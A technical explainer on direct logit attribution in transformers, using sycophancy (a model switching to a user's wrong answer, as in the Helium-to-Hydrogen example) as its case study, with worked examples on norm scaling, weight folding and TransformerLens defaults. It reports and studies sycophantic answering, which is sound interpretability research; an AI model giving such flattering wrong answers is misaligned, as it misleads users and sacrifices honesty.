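# How the final normalisation layer and the unembedding affect per-component logit attribution for sycophantic answers

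## Splitting a sycophantic answer into component contributions

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to flatter users or to agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In one easily tested form, a model answers a factual question correctly when the user offers no opinion, but gives a sycophantic wrong answer when the user claims to believe it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts, want to know which parts cause this change. Many use direct logit attribution (DLA), a method that splits the model's score for an answer into one contribution per part. The split is complicated by the network's final normalisation layer, which divides the sum of all the parts by a number that itself depends on all of them. There is more than one defensible way to divide the result among the parts, and different ways can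 rank the parts differently.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests three open-weight chat models of seven to nine billion parameters on four-option questions from science, medicine and engineering. In one example, the model picks the correct option, (D) Helium, but switches to (B) Hydrogen when the researchers add a line in which the user names (B). Both prompts end in the middle of the model's reply, just after an opening bracket, so that the next token is the letter of the answer. The researchers identified questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, including when they swapped the letters of two options and again when they swapped the texts. Of these questions, 32.8% flipped under at least one wrong opinion.

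We need to explain one decision at one position in the text. Any of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers could have helped raise Hydrogen's score above Helium's.

### The residual stream and the logit difference

These models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, while MLP layers, which are small networks of neurons, work on one position at a time.

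The heads of one layer run in parallel. Ordinary code stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which hides the fact that the heads are separable. Elhage and colleagues show that the operation equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products. After the last layer, then, the residual stream at the final token is a plain sum:

x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

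A component is anything that supplies one of these terms: the token embedding, an attention head, an MLP layer or a bias (a constant vector that a layer adds regardless of its input).

To get from x to an answer, the model normalises x and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, for instance, has 50,257 of them. Each row yields one score, the token's logit, and a function called the softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. For a sycophantic answer the quantity of interest is the logit difference,

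L = logit of the user's wrong answer − logit of the correct answer

which is positive when the model sides with the user. (Chen and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their sign is the opposite.) Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, and a difference cancels such shifts. It also translates into odds, because the model gives the user's answer e^L times the probability of the correct one. Probabilities themselves would be a poor thing to split. As *IG-Lens* (2026) notes, DLA adds up in logits but yields no additive split of a probability.

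### The final norm

Two kinds of normalisation layer are in common use. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights γ and a learned bias β:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where μ is the mean of the entries xⱼ and σ = √(mean of (xⱼ − μ)² + ε)

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias:

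RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/σ, where σ = √(mean of xⱼ² + ε)

In both norms, σ is the scale. Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), on the hypothesis that LayerNorm succeeds because of re-scaling and that re-centring contributes very little. The two norms give the same result for a vector with zero mean, apart from LayerNorm's bias.

Much of the evidence on how norms distort attribution comes from models that use LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Most open-weight models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, and *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families among them. All three models in the Helium experiment therefore use RMSNorm. Both norms divide by σ, which is the step that causes trouble for attribution, so the difference matters less than it might seem.

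Some models have additional norms. The model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) normalises the output of each attention or MLP layer before adding it to the stream, and also normalises the stream before the unembedding. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which examines norm weights in 16 models from nine families, classes OLMo 2 as a model with norms after its layers. When a norm acts on the joint output of an attention layer, x is still a sum over layers, but splitting a layer's term into heads requires dividing each head's output by that norm's shared scale, then by the final norm's.

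With RMSNorm, the logit difference takes a compact form. Subtract the unembedding row of the correct answer from that of the user's answer, multiply the result entry by entry by γ, and call it the answer direction u. Then

L = u·x / σ(x)

where u·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. LayerNorm gives the same expression once u also absorbs the subtraction of the mean, with the bias β contributing only a constant that L leaves out.

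### Where the sum stops being a sum

The numerator splits without trouble: u·x = u·c₁ + u·c₂ + … + u·cₙ. The scale does not. Leaving out ε, the RMSNorm scale satisfies

d·σ² = (sum of the squared lengths of the components) + 2 × (sum of cᵢ·cⱼ over all pairs)

and the second term belongs to pairs of components, not to any one of them. On top of that comes a square root, and then a division.

A four-dimensional RMSNorm model can illustrate this. Its answer direction is u = (5, 0, 0, 0), and four components make up its final residual stream.

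| Component | Vector | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | a push towards the user's answer and nothing else |
| Late MLP M | (3, 7, 0, 0) | a smaller push the same way, and a large part at right angles to it |
| Head B | (−2, 0, 0, 0) | a push towards the correct answer |
| Embedding E | (1, 1, 0, 0) | a little in each of the first two dimensions |
| Sum x | (6, 8, 0, 0) | |

The scale is σ = √((36 + 64)/4) = 5 and the numerator is u·x = 30, so L = 6. The model gives the user's wrong answer about 400 times the probability of the correct one.

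The 5 comes from the squared length of x, which is 100. The squared lengths of the four individual vectors are 16, 58, 4 and 2, which add up to 80. The remaining 20 comes from the six pairs of vectors, some of which point in similar directions and some in opposing ones. Arithmetic alone doesn't determine how much of that 20 belongs to A and how much to M.

The second dimension is a bigger problem. The answer direction is zero in that dimension, so nothing a component adds there can favour either answer through the numerator. But if the 8 in the second place of x were 0, the scale would fall from 5 to 3 and L would rise from 6 to 10. A component can therefore weaken the sycophantic answer by making the vector longer in an unrelated direction, without adding anything in favour of the correct answer.

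σ is the length of x divided by √d, so L = √d × |u| × cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and x. L therefore depends on the direction of the stream x but not on its length. Here √d × |u| is 10 and cos θ is 0.6, so L is 6. Doubling every component would double both the numerator u · x and σ, leaving L unchanged.

Normalising each component separately fails for the same reason. Head A would come out at +10 and head B at −10, although A is twice as long as B, so the results would lose the size information that a ranking needs.

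### Direct logit attribution and where it came from

DLA gets round the problem by borrowing the scale from the run that actually took place:

DLA(c) = u·c / σ(x)

The researcher runs the model once, records σ at the final norm, and divides every component's projection on u by σ. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) states the resulting split as a proposition, in which the terms for the embedding, the heads and the MLP layers are all divided by one shared scale. In its Qwen model, fourteen heads account for half of the direct swing in the margin between two labels, and 46 account for 80% of it. DLA studies usually report numbers of this kind.

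DLA grew out of the logit lens, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. Nostalgebraist took the residual stream from the middle layers of GPT-2 and multiplied it by the unembedding, as if the network ended there. The results looked like early guesses at the next word, which later layers refined. The logit lens is applied to the whole stream accumulated up to some depth, whereas DLA is applied to what a single component adds to it. Nostalgebraist also had to choose how to handle the norm, and took the vectors after normalisation but before the learned weights.

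A year later, Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra for writing small transformers as a sum of paths from input to logits, including a direct path from a token's embedding to the unembedding. They left layer normalisation out of the main text. In an appendix, they explained that every part of the normalisation except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and that the division scales all paths through that norm by a variable factor.

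In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. They measured the logit difference between the two names, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. To check what certain late heads were doing, they projected each head's output onto the unembedding vectors of the names. They acknowledge in a footnote that these products lack the proper scaling because of the final norm. They add that the approximations they tried were complicated and gave similar correlations.

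There is still no single convention for handling layer normalisation. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) includes the learned weights and fixes the scale at its value in the forward pass. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores layer normalisation when setting up its decomposition. Both papers call the procedure direct logit attribution.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

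*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) isolates a head's direct effect on the logits with a formula that omits the norm for simplicity. If a is the output of one head and R(a) is everything that later layers compute in its presence, then the logits are W_U·a + W_U·R(a), where W_U is the unembedding. The first term is the head's direct effect. The second term, which direct attribution excludes, includes the head's effects through later components.

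The terms "total effect", "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias that treats neurons as mediators between a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and the continuation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the terms for transformer components. A total effect is the result of changing a component's output and letting every later layer respond. A direct effect is the result of making the same change while holding all other components at their original values. An indirect effect is the result of keeping the component's original output while giving the others the values they would have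 had under the change. Only components at the final token position can have a direct effect on the answer, because anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head to reach the final one.

A component's direct and total effects can differ widely. An early head may add a vector that is unrelated to the answer tokens until a later layer converts it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that a direct score is then misleading because later heads may amplify or cancel the contribution, or because it favours the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. In the Helium setting, Chen and colleagues found heads of this type that carry the user's opinion several layers before the answer can be read through the unembedding. A component's total effect can also be much smaller than its direct effect. When McGrath and colleagues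 replaced the output of single attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, later layers changed their own outputs and, in the middle of the network, restored roughly 70% of the lost logit.

"Direct effect" unfortunately has several meanings in this literature, and the final norm is mostly to blame. McGrath and colleagues hold σ fixed, so that their direct effect is essentially DLA. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define theirs through a linear approximation of the norm. Wang and colleagues let a head's influence run through later MLPs and still count it as direct. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtract the component from the final residual stream, apply the norm afresh to what is left, and take the difference in output:

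direct effect(c) = L(x) − L(x − c)

The term is best reserved for this last sense, because DLA already has its own name. A positive value means the component supported the user's answer.

### Three aims and no common number

The competing formulas measure different things. Freezing the scale, as DLA does, gives a list of contributions that add up exactly to L. Replacing the norm with its linear approximation at the observed x gives local sensitivity, the amount by which L would change if a component's vector grew slightly. Rerunning the norm without the component gives the effect of removing it. All three assume that the norm's fixed weights have already been folded into the answer direction.

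Because of the final norm, no single list of numbers can do all of this. If every component grows by one per cent, so does the whole stream, but the norm cancels the growth, so L doesn't change. To first order, the components' sensitivities must therefore sum to zero, whatever the value of L. In the four-dimensional example, an account of the output must sum to 6, so it cannot be the same list as the sensitivities. Removal scores need not sum to either 6 or 0, because removing a component changes the divisor for the others.

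The gap between the first aim and the third is large in practice. Baroni and colleagues computed DLA and the direct effect for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences, scoring the correct next token. The two differed on average by 49% of the typical size of a direct effect. This error in magnitude could leave the order of the heads intact if it scaled all the scores equally, or change the order if it mainly affected components like M whose output lies largely outside the answer direction.

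## Folding the norm's fixed weights and choosing the answer direction

All three calculations begin by projecting each component onto the answer direction u. To build u, a researcher folds the final norm's fixed weights into the unembedding and chooses which output tokens represent the user's answer and the correct answer. Neither step involves the scale σ, but a mistake in either can change how the components rank.

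### Moving the mean, γ and β into the unembedding

When the final norm is a LayerNorm, the unembedding W_U acts on its output, and some models add a bias b to the logits at the end:

logits = W_U (γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β) + b

Folding rewrites this expression so that the division is the only operation left in the norm. Working backwards from the unembedding is easiest.

The bias β is the same for every input, so W_U β adds a fixed number to each token's logit. We can fold it into the output bias, which becomes b′ = b + W_U β.

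The weights γ fold into the rows of the unembedding, because multiplying a vector entry by entry by γ and then taking its dot product with a row w gives the same number as taking the original vector's dot product with γ ⊙ w.

Subtracting the mean can also move across the dot product. The mean of x is the sum of its entries divided by d, so

w·(x − μ) = w·x − (sum of w's entries) × (sum of x's entries) / d

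and the right-hand side stays the same when w and x change places. Subtracting the mean from the row therefore has the same effect as subtracting it from the stream. The row in question is the one that already contains γ. Together, the three moves give

logits = W′x/σ + b′

where each row of W′ is γ ⊙ w minus its own mean.

A three-dimensional example confirms the algebra. Take x = (1, 2, 6), γ = (2, 1, 1), β = (0.5, 0, 0) and a row w = (1, 0, 2). The original norm subtracts the mean of 3, which leaves (−2, −1, 3) with σ ≈ 2.16. Multiplying by γ gives (−4, −1, 3), whose dot product with w is 2. Dividing by σ gives 0.93, and β adds 0.5. In the folded version, γ ⊙ w is (2, 0, 2), and subtracting its mean gives (2/3, −4/3, 2/3). The dot product of this vector with the original x is also 2, so dividing by σ and adding 0.5 gives the same result.

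RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean and has no β, so only γ is folded. The *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation for TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for inspecting transformers, gives the same formulas for γ and β. The library also applies them to the norms inside the network, merging each norm's weights into the linear layers that take its output.

Folding does not remove the scale σ. The four-dimensional example in the previous section was already folded, and its scale still depended on every component. *Further comments*, a derivation on GitHub that accompanies TransformerLens, suggests that the scale becomes a concern once a circuit makes up a good fraction of the stream's norm.

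### Why leaving out γ can reorder the components

A researcher who works with the raw unembedding matrix and forgets γ projects the components on the wrong direction. Suppose that the two answers' raw unembedding rows differ by (1, 1) and that γ = (2, 0.5). The correct answer direction is u = (2, 0.5). Three components write to the stream of an RMSNorm model:

| Component | Vector | Score without γ | Score with γ | Score with γ − 1 in place of γ |
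|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | (0, 3) | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| R | (1, −2) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Without γ, Q contributes most to the user's answer. With γ, it comes second, well behind P. The raw direction also gives R's contribution the wrong sign, so R appears to support the correct answer when it actually supports the user's.

The last column shows a mistake that is easy to make with Google's Gemma models. According to Forgather's *Gemma-3 (text)*, notes on converting Gemma 3 to another format, the model's RMSNorm multiplies by one plus the stored weight, and the stored weights start training at zero. In the example, the file would contain (1, −0.5). Reading those numbers as γ gives a third ranking, in which Q pushes against the user's answer.

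The size of the error from leaving out γ depends on how uneven its entries are. If they were all equal, leaving it out would multiply every score by the same factor and keep the components in the same order, but unequal entries can change that order. Leaving out σ changes the units of the scores but not their order within a single prompt, because every component shares the same σ.

A simple test of the folding is to divide every component's score by σ and add up the results, which must equal the model's actual logit difference, L. In the table σ is √5, so L is 6.5/√5 = 2.91. After the same division, the scores without γ add up to 1.79 and those with the stored weights to 1.12, so both fail. The test needs every component, including the embedding and any biases, so a study that scores only attention heads can't use it.

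### What TransformerLens does by default

For years, TransformerLens users rarely had to think about any of this, because HookedTransformer.from_pretrained by default processes a model's weights in four ways when it loads the model.

| Option | What it does | Effect on the logits | Effect on the components' shares of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| fold_ln | Merges γ and β into the next linear layer | None | Puts γ into the answer direction |
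| center_writing_weights | Removes the mean from everything that components add to the stream | None, if the norms are LayerNorms | None |
| center_unembed | Subtracts the average row of the unembedding from every row | Shifts all logits at a position by one amount | None |
| fold_value_biases | Moves the constant part of each head's output into the layer's bias | None | Changes the scores of heads |

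Centring the writing weights subtracts an average over the d entries of a vector and relies on LayerNorm discarding that average. RMSNorm doesn't discard it, so users should switch off centring and bias folding when they fold an RMSNorm, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. Centring the unembedding instead subtracts an average over the vocabulary and relies on the softmax ignoring a constant added to all logits.

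Folding the value biases can change how heads rank even though the model's output stays the same. A head averages value vectors from earlier positions, with attention weights that add up to 1. If each value vector includes the same bias, the average includes it too, whatever the head attends to, so the head's output contains a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt. Suppose a head scores 2.0 on the answer direction and 1.5 of that comes from the constant. Folding moves the 1.5 to the layer's bias and leaves the head with 0.5. The lower score is a better guide to what makes the model follow the user, because a constant can't respond to the user's opinion. Two papers that differ in this setting would report different scores for the same head.

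These defaults changed on 17 April 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new interface, TransformerBridge, which wraps the original Hugging Face model code and preserves its raw weights. Users who want the old processing now have to call `enable_compatibility_mode`. The older interface still works, but new code is supposed to use the bridge. The TransformerLens migration guide calls the change in defaults the biggest behavioural change in the release and lists DLA among the analyses that need the extra call.

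TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says that raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions" for the logit lens and DLA. This happens because of how logit_attrs, the function that computes the scores, works. Its code, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, looks up the two tokens' unembedding vectors, subtracts one from the other, divides each component by the recorded σ and takes the dot product. It doesn't multiply by γ, because it relies on the loading step to have put γ into the unembedding. With raw weights, it therefore returns numbers like those in the "without γ" column above. If someone updated only the loading call in an old notebook, the notebook would run without an error but could rank the components differently.

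The compatibility guide also advises against the mode for anyone who needs logits that match Hugging Face's, on the grounds that folding changes the weights. By the algebra above, folding changes the logits only by rounding error. Centring the unembedding does change them, but it shifts both answers' logits by the same amount, so L should match in either mode.

TransformerLens' older loader doesn't fold the norm weights of some models, even when the user asks for it. According to *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, it switches folding off with a warning for OLMo 2, whose norms come after its layers, and for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs (the experts). TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains that a tiny rounding error can send a token to a different expert, and reports logit errors with a standard deviation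 of about 0.002 for the Mixtral model in half precision. It recommends skipping the weight processing for mixture-of-experts models, which is sensible for running them but leaves γ out of logit_attrs.

The two recommendations don't really conflict, because DLA requires u but doesn't require rewriting the model. A researcher can load the raw weights, build u from γ and the two answers' unembedding rows, and project the components onto it. This also avoids a complication in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Multiplying γ into that matrix would corrupt the embeddings, so the TransformerLens code first makes a separate copy for the unembedding.

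### One logit or a difference

Once γ is folded in, the next step is to choose which output to explain. The logit of the user's answer can mislead on its own, because many components raise it for reasons unrelated to the user. For example, there might be four components at the point where the model must answer (B) Hydrogen or (D) Helium, with the division by σ already done.

| Component | What it adds | Logit of B | Logit of B, centred over the vocabulary | B minus D |
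|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4 to every token | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 5 to each of the letters A, B, C and D | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| S | 2 to B, −1 to D | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| K | 3 to D | 0 | 0 | −3 |

When components are ranked by their contribution to the raw logit of B, F comes first and G second, but neither is related to sycophancy. F makes the model answer with an option letter rather than other text, and G doesn't change any probabilities. K, the component that supports the correct answer, scores zero.

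Centring the unembedding removes G. According to its documentation, the option is meant to make users less likely to be misled by components that add something to every logit. Centring leaves F almost unchanged because the average is taken over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, F raises that average by only 0.0004. Anything that the two answers share but most other tokens lack remains after centring, and this may be a large part of what the model computes in a multiple-choice prompt.

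The logit difference cancels everything the two answers share, including G and F, and leaves K. It also makes centring redundant, because subtracting the same average row from both answers' rows doesn't change their difference. The logit difference is therefore the right output for studying why the model prefers one answer over another. A single logit suits a different question, such as why the model answers with a letter and not a word.

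A component that raises B's logit by 3 changes the difference between B and D by as much as one that lowers D's logit by 3, although only the first supports the user's answer in particular. The second makes A and C more likely relative to D by just as much, and might be better described as suppressing what the model knows. In a four-option question, a researcher can separate the two by comparing B with the average of the other three letters, which gives the first component a score of 3 and the second a score of 1. Reporting the contributions to B and D separately, each centred over the vocabulary, also distinguishes them.

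The choice of output also affects how much the final norm matters. An intervention that changes σ rescales the entire measured output. A 2% fall in σ raises a logit of 20 by about 0.4, but raises a logit difference of 4 by only 0.08. Adding a constant to every logit would change the first figure but not the second. Rushing and Nanda, who score the single correct next token, centre the logits for this reason. Baroni and colleagues also scored a single token, so their 49% gap between DLA and the direct effect could be smaller or larger for L.

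### Which token stands for an answer

A simple answer can have several spellings. Tokenisers, which cut text into tokens, commonly distinguish "Yes" from " yes" with a leading space and a small letter, and "B" from " B". Each spelling has its own row in the unembedding, and therefore its own direction. The documentation of logit_attrs includes a warning that choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult", and a suggestion to also look at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary.

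The last character of the prompt usually determines which spelling of the answer matters. Chen and colleagues' prompts end with an opening bracket, so the model continues with a bare letter. If the prompt stopped one character earlier, both answers might begin with the same bracket token, leaving no logit difference to explain at that position. Some tokenisers may also have a single token for the bracket and letter together, "(B", in which case the model chooses its answer one step sooner. TransformerLens raises an error if given a string that isn't exactly one token. This catches a "(B" that is really two tokens, but not a " B" used where the model would write "B".

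One response is to include every plausible spelling. The probability that the model says yes in some form is the sum of the probabilities of the spellings, and the matching score is

logit of the set = log(e^l₁ + e^l₂ + … )

where l₁, l₂ and so on are the individual logits. This is not a linear function of the normalised stream, so it has no exact split into components even with σ held fixed. Averaging the spellings' unembedding rows restores linearity but can distort the ranking badly. Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 10 and " yes" a logit of 4, and a component raises only " yes" by 2. On the average of the two rows, that component scores 1. The logit of the set rises by less than 0.02, because the model was hardly ever going to write " yes".

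Weighting each row by its spelling's share of the set's probability is better. In this example, " yes" has a share of about 0.25%, so the component scores 0.005, which is close enough to its true effect to keep the component off the top of the list. The weighted scores add up to the weighted average of the logits, which for two spellings is at most 0.7 below the logit of the set. When one spelling has nearly all the probability, using that token alone gives almost the same result and is easier to report.

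### How the answer format selects the components

The model could answer the Helium question by choosing a letter, saying yes or no to "Is it hydrogen?", or writing the element's name. The false belief is the same each time, but the answer direction is "B" minus "D" in the first case, "Yes" minus "No" in the second, and " Hydrogen" minus " Helium" in the third. A component's projections on these three directions need not match.

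When the answers are letters, a head that copies the letter in the user's message to the answer position can have a large direct score, and so can a component that raises B's logit relative to D's in any question. Biases toward particular letters should average out if the user's answer and the correct answer take each letter equally often. The copying head's score would remain, which is correct because the head transmits the user's opinion. In the yes/no version, the user's message contains no letter to copy, so the same head might contribute nothing.

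The yes/no format inflates the scores of components that promote agreement in general. If "Yes" is always the sycophantic answer, a component that adds 1 to the "Yes" logit on every prompt always scores +1 and looks like a cause of sycophancy, even though it would do the same when the user is right. The remedy is to word half the questions so that siding with the user requires "No", for instance by asking whether the user is mistaken. That component then scores +1 on one half and −1 on the other.

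With free-form answers, DLA can also credit components that handle content. An MLP layer that adds a fact about balloons or stars may raise " Helium" directly, whereas in the letter format a later head would have to convert that fact into a "D" before it could register in DLA. The same MLP could therefore rank high in the free-form format and near zero in the letter format while performing the same computation. The answer direction also changes from question to question, so an average over many questions combines projections onto different vectors. A component that copies words from the user's message can score well on all of them, whereas the contribution of stored facts may come from different layers for different facts.

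A chat model that writes freely may open with "You're right" and name the element some words later, when the preceding text already implies hydrogen. DLA at the element's name would then pick out components that keep the answer consistent with that text. The components that produced "You're right" would have acted several tokens earlier, on a pair of tokens that the analysis doesn't compare. A fixed opening to the reply, such as Chen and colleagues' bracket, avoids this problem but limits the study to a narrower behaviour than the one users meet.

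A ranking of components that holds in only one format may still be correct for that format, but it supports only a claim about "B" over "D". A claim about sycophancy in general would require the same components to appear when the answer tokens change.

### Gemma's cap on the logits

In some Gemma models one more operation comes after the unembedding. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on the model, describes a soft cap that keeps every final logit between −30 and 30:

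capped logit = 30 × tanh(logit/30)

Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. The model applies a similar cap of 50 inside its attention layers, but that cap affects what the components compute, not how their outputs add up at the end.

Raw logits of 24 for the user's answer and 20 for the correct one become about 19.9 and 17.5. The difference shrinks from 4 to 2.4, and the odds in favour of the sycophantic answer fall from about 55 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The sign of the difference can't change, because tanh is an increasing function.

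The cap does change the effect of adding the same amount to every logit. Adding 10 to both raw logits reduces the capped difference to 1.5, although the raw difference is still 4. Component G from the earlier table, which raises every logit equally, now influences the answer. TransformerLens therefore does not centre the unembedding of a model with a capped output, since centring would change the model's probabilities.

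The cap can also reorder components whose raw scores are close. Suppose the user's answer has a raw logit of 24, where the cap's slope is 0.56, and the correct answer has a raw logit of 20, where the slope is 0.66. A component that slightly raises the user's answer then has less effect on the capped difference than one that lowers the correct answer by the same small amount, although both change the raw difference equally. DLA as usually computed stops at the raw logits, which is reasonable provided the researcher describes the result as a split of the raw difference and not of the model's log-odds.

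*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measures how much the cap matters by running Gemma 2 with and without it on the same weights, test pairs and hidden states. The paper examines how well a first-order approximation describes the step from the final hidden state to the output. It finds that the cap accounts for most, but not all, of the difference between Gemma 2 and the other models tested, and attributes the size of the error to the cap's curvature acting together with the final norm's.

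Whether a Gemma model has the cap depends on its generation. The configuration for the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in the Gemma library's documentation sets no final cap, while a configuration file for a Gemma 4 model on Hugging Face again includes one, set to 30. Two Gemma models with the same raw logit difference give the same odds if neither has the cap, but with the cap the odds also depend on how high the two logits are.

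## Freezing the scale

Once a researcher has built the answer direction u, only the division by σ prevents them from splitting the logit difference L. One solution is to treat σ as a constant, which Baroni and colleagues call the most common approach in interpretability work. DLA is the simplest application of this approach.

### How the contributions add up to L

DLA divides each component's projection on u by the σ recorded in the original run. The component outputs and σ come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In the running four-dimensional example, u is (5, 0, 0, 0) and σ is 5.

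| Component | Projection u·c | DLA |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 20 | 4 |
| Late MLP M | 15 | 3 |
| Embedding E | 5 | 1 |
| Head B | −10 | −2 |
| Sum | 30 | 6 |

The scores add up to L, which is 6. This holds for any model and any prompt, because all the scores share a denominator and the dot product is linear:

u·c₁/σ + … + u·cₙ/σ = u·(c₁ + … + cₙ)/σ = u·x/σ = L

The proof holds however finely the researcher divides the residual stream. A layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. A head's score is the sum of what it brings in from each earlier token, so a researcher can measure separately how much comes from the user's stated opinion and how much comes from the question.

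The scores can add up to L without being individually correct, since moving 1 from A's score to M's would also leave a total of 6. DLA is the only split that adds up and also makes every score proportional to the component's projection on u, with the same factor for all. Proportionality is a choice, and it leaves out M's effect on σ. M scores 3, as if the 7 it adds in the second dimension had no effect, although that 7 is most of the reason σ is as large as 5. L would fall by 3 if M were removed and the norm still divided by 5, but removing M would also change the divisor.

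A researcher who gives logit_attrs, the TransformerLens function for DLA, the outputs at the last token of a single prompt also needs to select the last position for the scale. If they forget, the array shapes still match and the code runs, but it divides the outputs by each token's σ separately and returns one score per token, of which only the last is the DLA.

For the logit lens, the library can instead recompute the scale from each intermediate stream. This is reasonable for asking what the model would answer if it stopped at that depth, but the results don't line up with DLA. If the example's components enter the stream in the order E, A, M, B, the two readings are:

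| Stream after adding | Vector | L with its own scale | L with σ frozen at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 7.07 | 1 |
| A | (5, 1, 0, 0) | 9.81 | 5 |
| M | (8, 8, 0, 0) | 7.07 | 8 |
| B | (6, 8, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 |

The steps in the last column are 1, 4, 3 and −2, the same as the DLA scores. With recomputed scales, adding M lowers L by 2.74. A logit-lens plot and a DLA bar chart of the same run can therefore differ on whether a layer helped the user's answer, even when both are correct.

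### Rankings within one prompt and across many

Because all components share the same σ, a researcher who only wants to rank the heads on one prompt could skip the division.

Most studies average over many prompts, and σ differs from prompt to prompt. Two prompts and two heads are enough to reverse a ranking:

| | σ | Projection of P | Projection of Q | DLA of P | DLA of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
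| Prompt 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Q ranks first by average projection, but P ranks first by average DLA. Q's large projection occurs on a prompt where the final normalisation layer shrinks everything by a factor of 10, so it changes the model's output less than P's smaller projection does.

Some researchers might prefer to divide by the dataset's average scale, which is 6 here. P then scores 0.67 and Q scores 1.67. This puts the scores into roughly the right units, but Q still ranks ahead because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

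How far the rankings differ depends on whether a component's contributions rise and fall with σ. Since a projection is σ times the DLA, averaging over prompts gives

average projection = (average σ) × (average DLA) + covariance of σ and DLA

The covariance is −8 for P and +4 for Q. If σ barely varies, or varies independently of the components' contributions, the covariance is close to zero and the choice hardly matters. It could matter in a dataset that mixes subjects. A head that contributes mostly on chemistry questions will move up the undivided ranking if chemistry prompts have large residual-stream norms, and down if they have small ones.

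Dividing by each prompt's own σ is the better default because the average DLA scores then sum to the average L. If P and Q were the only components, L would be 4 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The average is 3, which is also the sum of the two average DLA scores. With the dataset-average scale, the scores sum to 2.33, which isn't the average of the model's actual outputs.

A dataset-average scale is exact in one case, when the model itself divides by that constant. Baroni and colleagues altered GPT-2 models so that every norm divides by a fixed number, an average of σ over many tokens. Replacing all the norms at once broke the models beyond repair, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement. The finished models' loss on filtered text was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. The need for fine-tuning suggests that an average scale is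 a poor approximation in an unaltered model, although the experiment replaced the internal norms as well as the final one. The team also found that the first token of a text and GPT-2's end-of-text token consistently have unusually large standard deviations, so an average scale should be taken over answer positions only.

Another practice is to report each component's share of L. Head A's share is 4/6, or 67%. Within a prompt, shares again preserve the components' order when L is positive, and σ cancels out. But averaging shares over prompts is risky because L is close to zero whenever the model gives the user's answer and the correct one similar logits. If two components contribute 4 and −3.9 and L is 0.1, their shares are 4,000% and −3,900%, and that one prompt can dominate the average. Sycophancy datasets are likely to contain many such prompts, since the user's opinion pushes L from negative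 to positive.

### A ranking that leaves the scale out

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* shows that an undivided projection can work well in practice. Its method, LOCOS, identifies attention heads that find a fact planted in a long text when the question shares no wording with that fact. Such a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while the vector it adds to the stream favours the answer "Yuki". LOCOS projects what a head brings in from each earlier token onto the answer's unembedding vector. It sums the projections for the planted fact's tokens, subtracts the average sum for an equally long stretch of other text, and averages the result over the steps at which the model produces a correct answer token.

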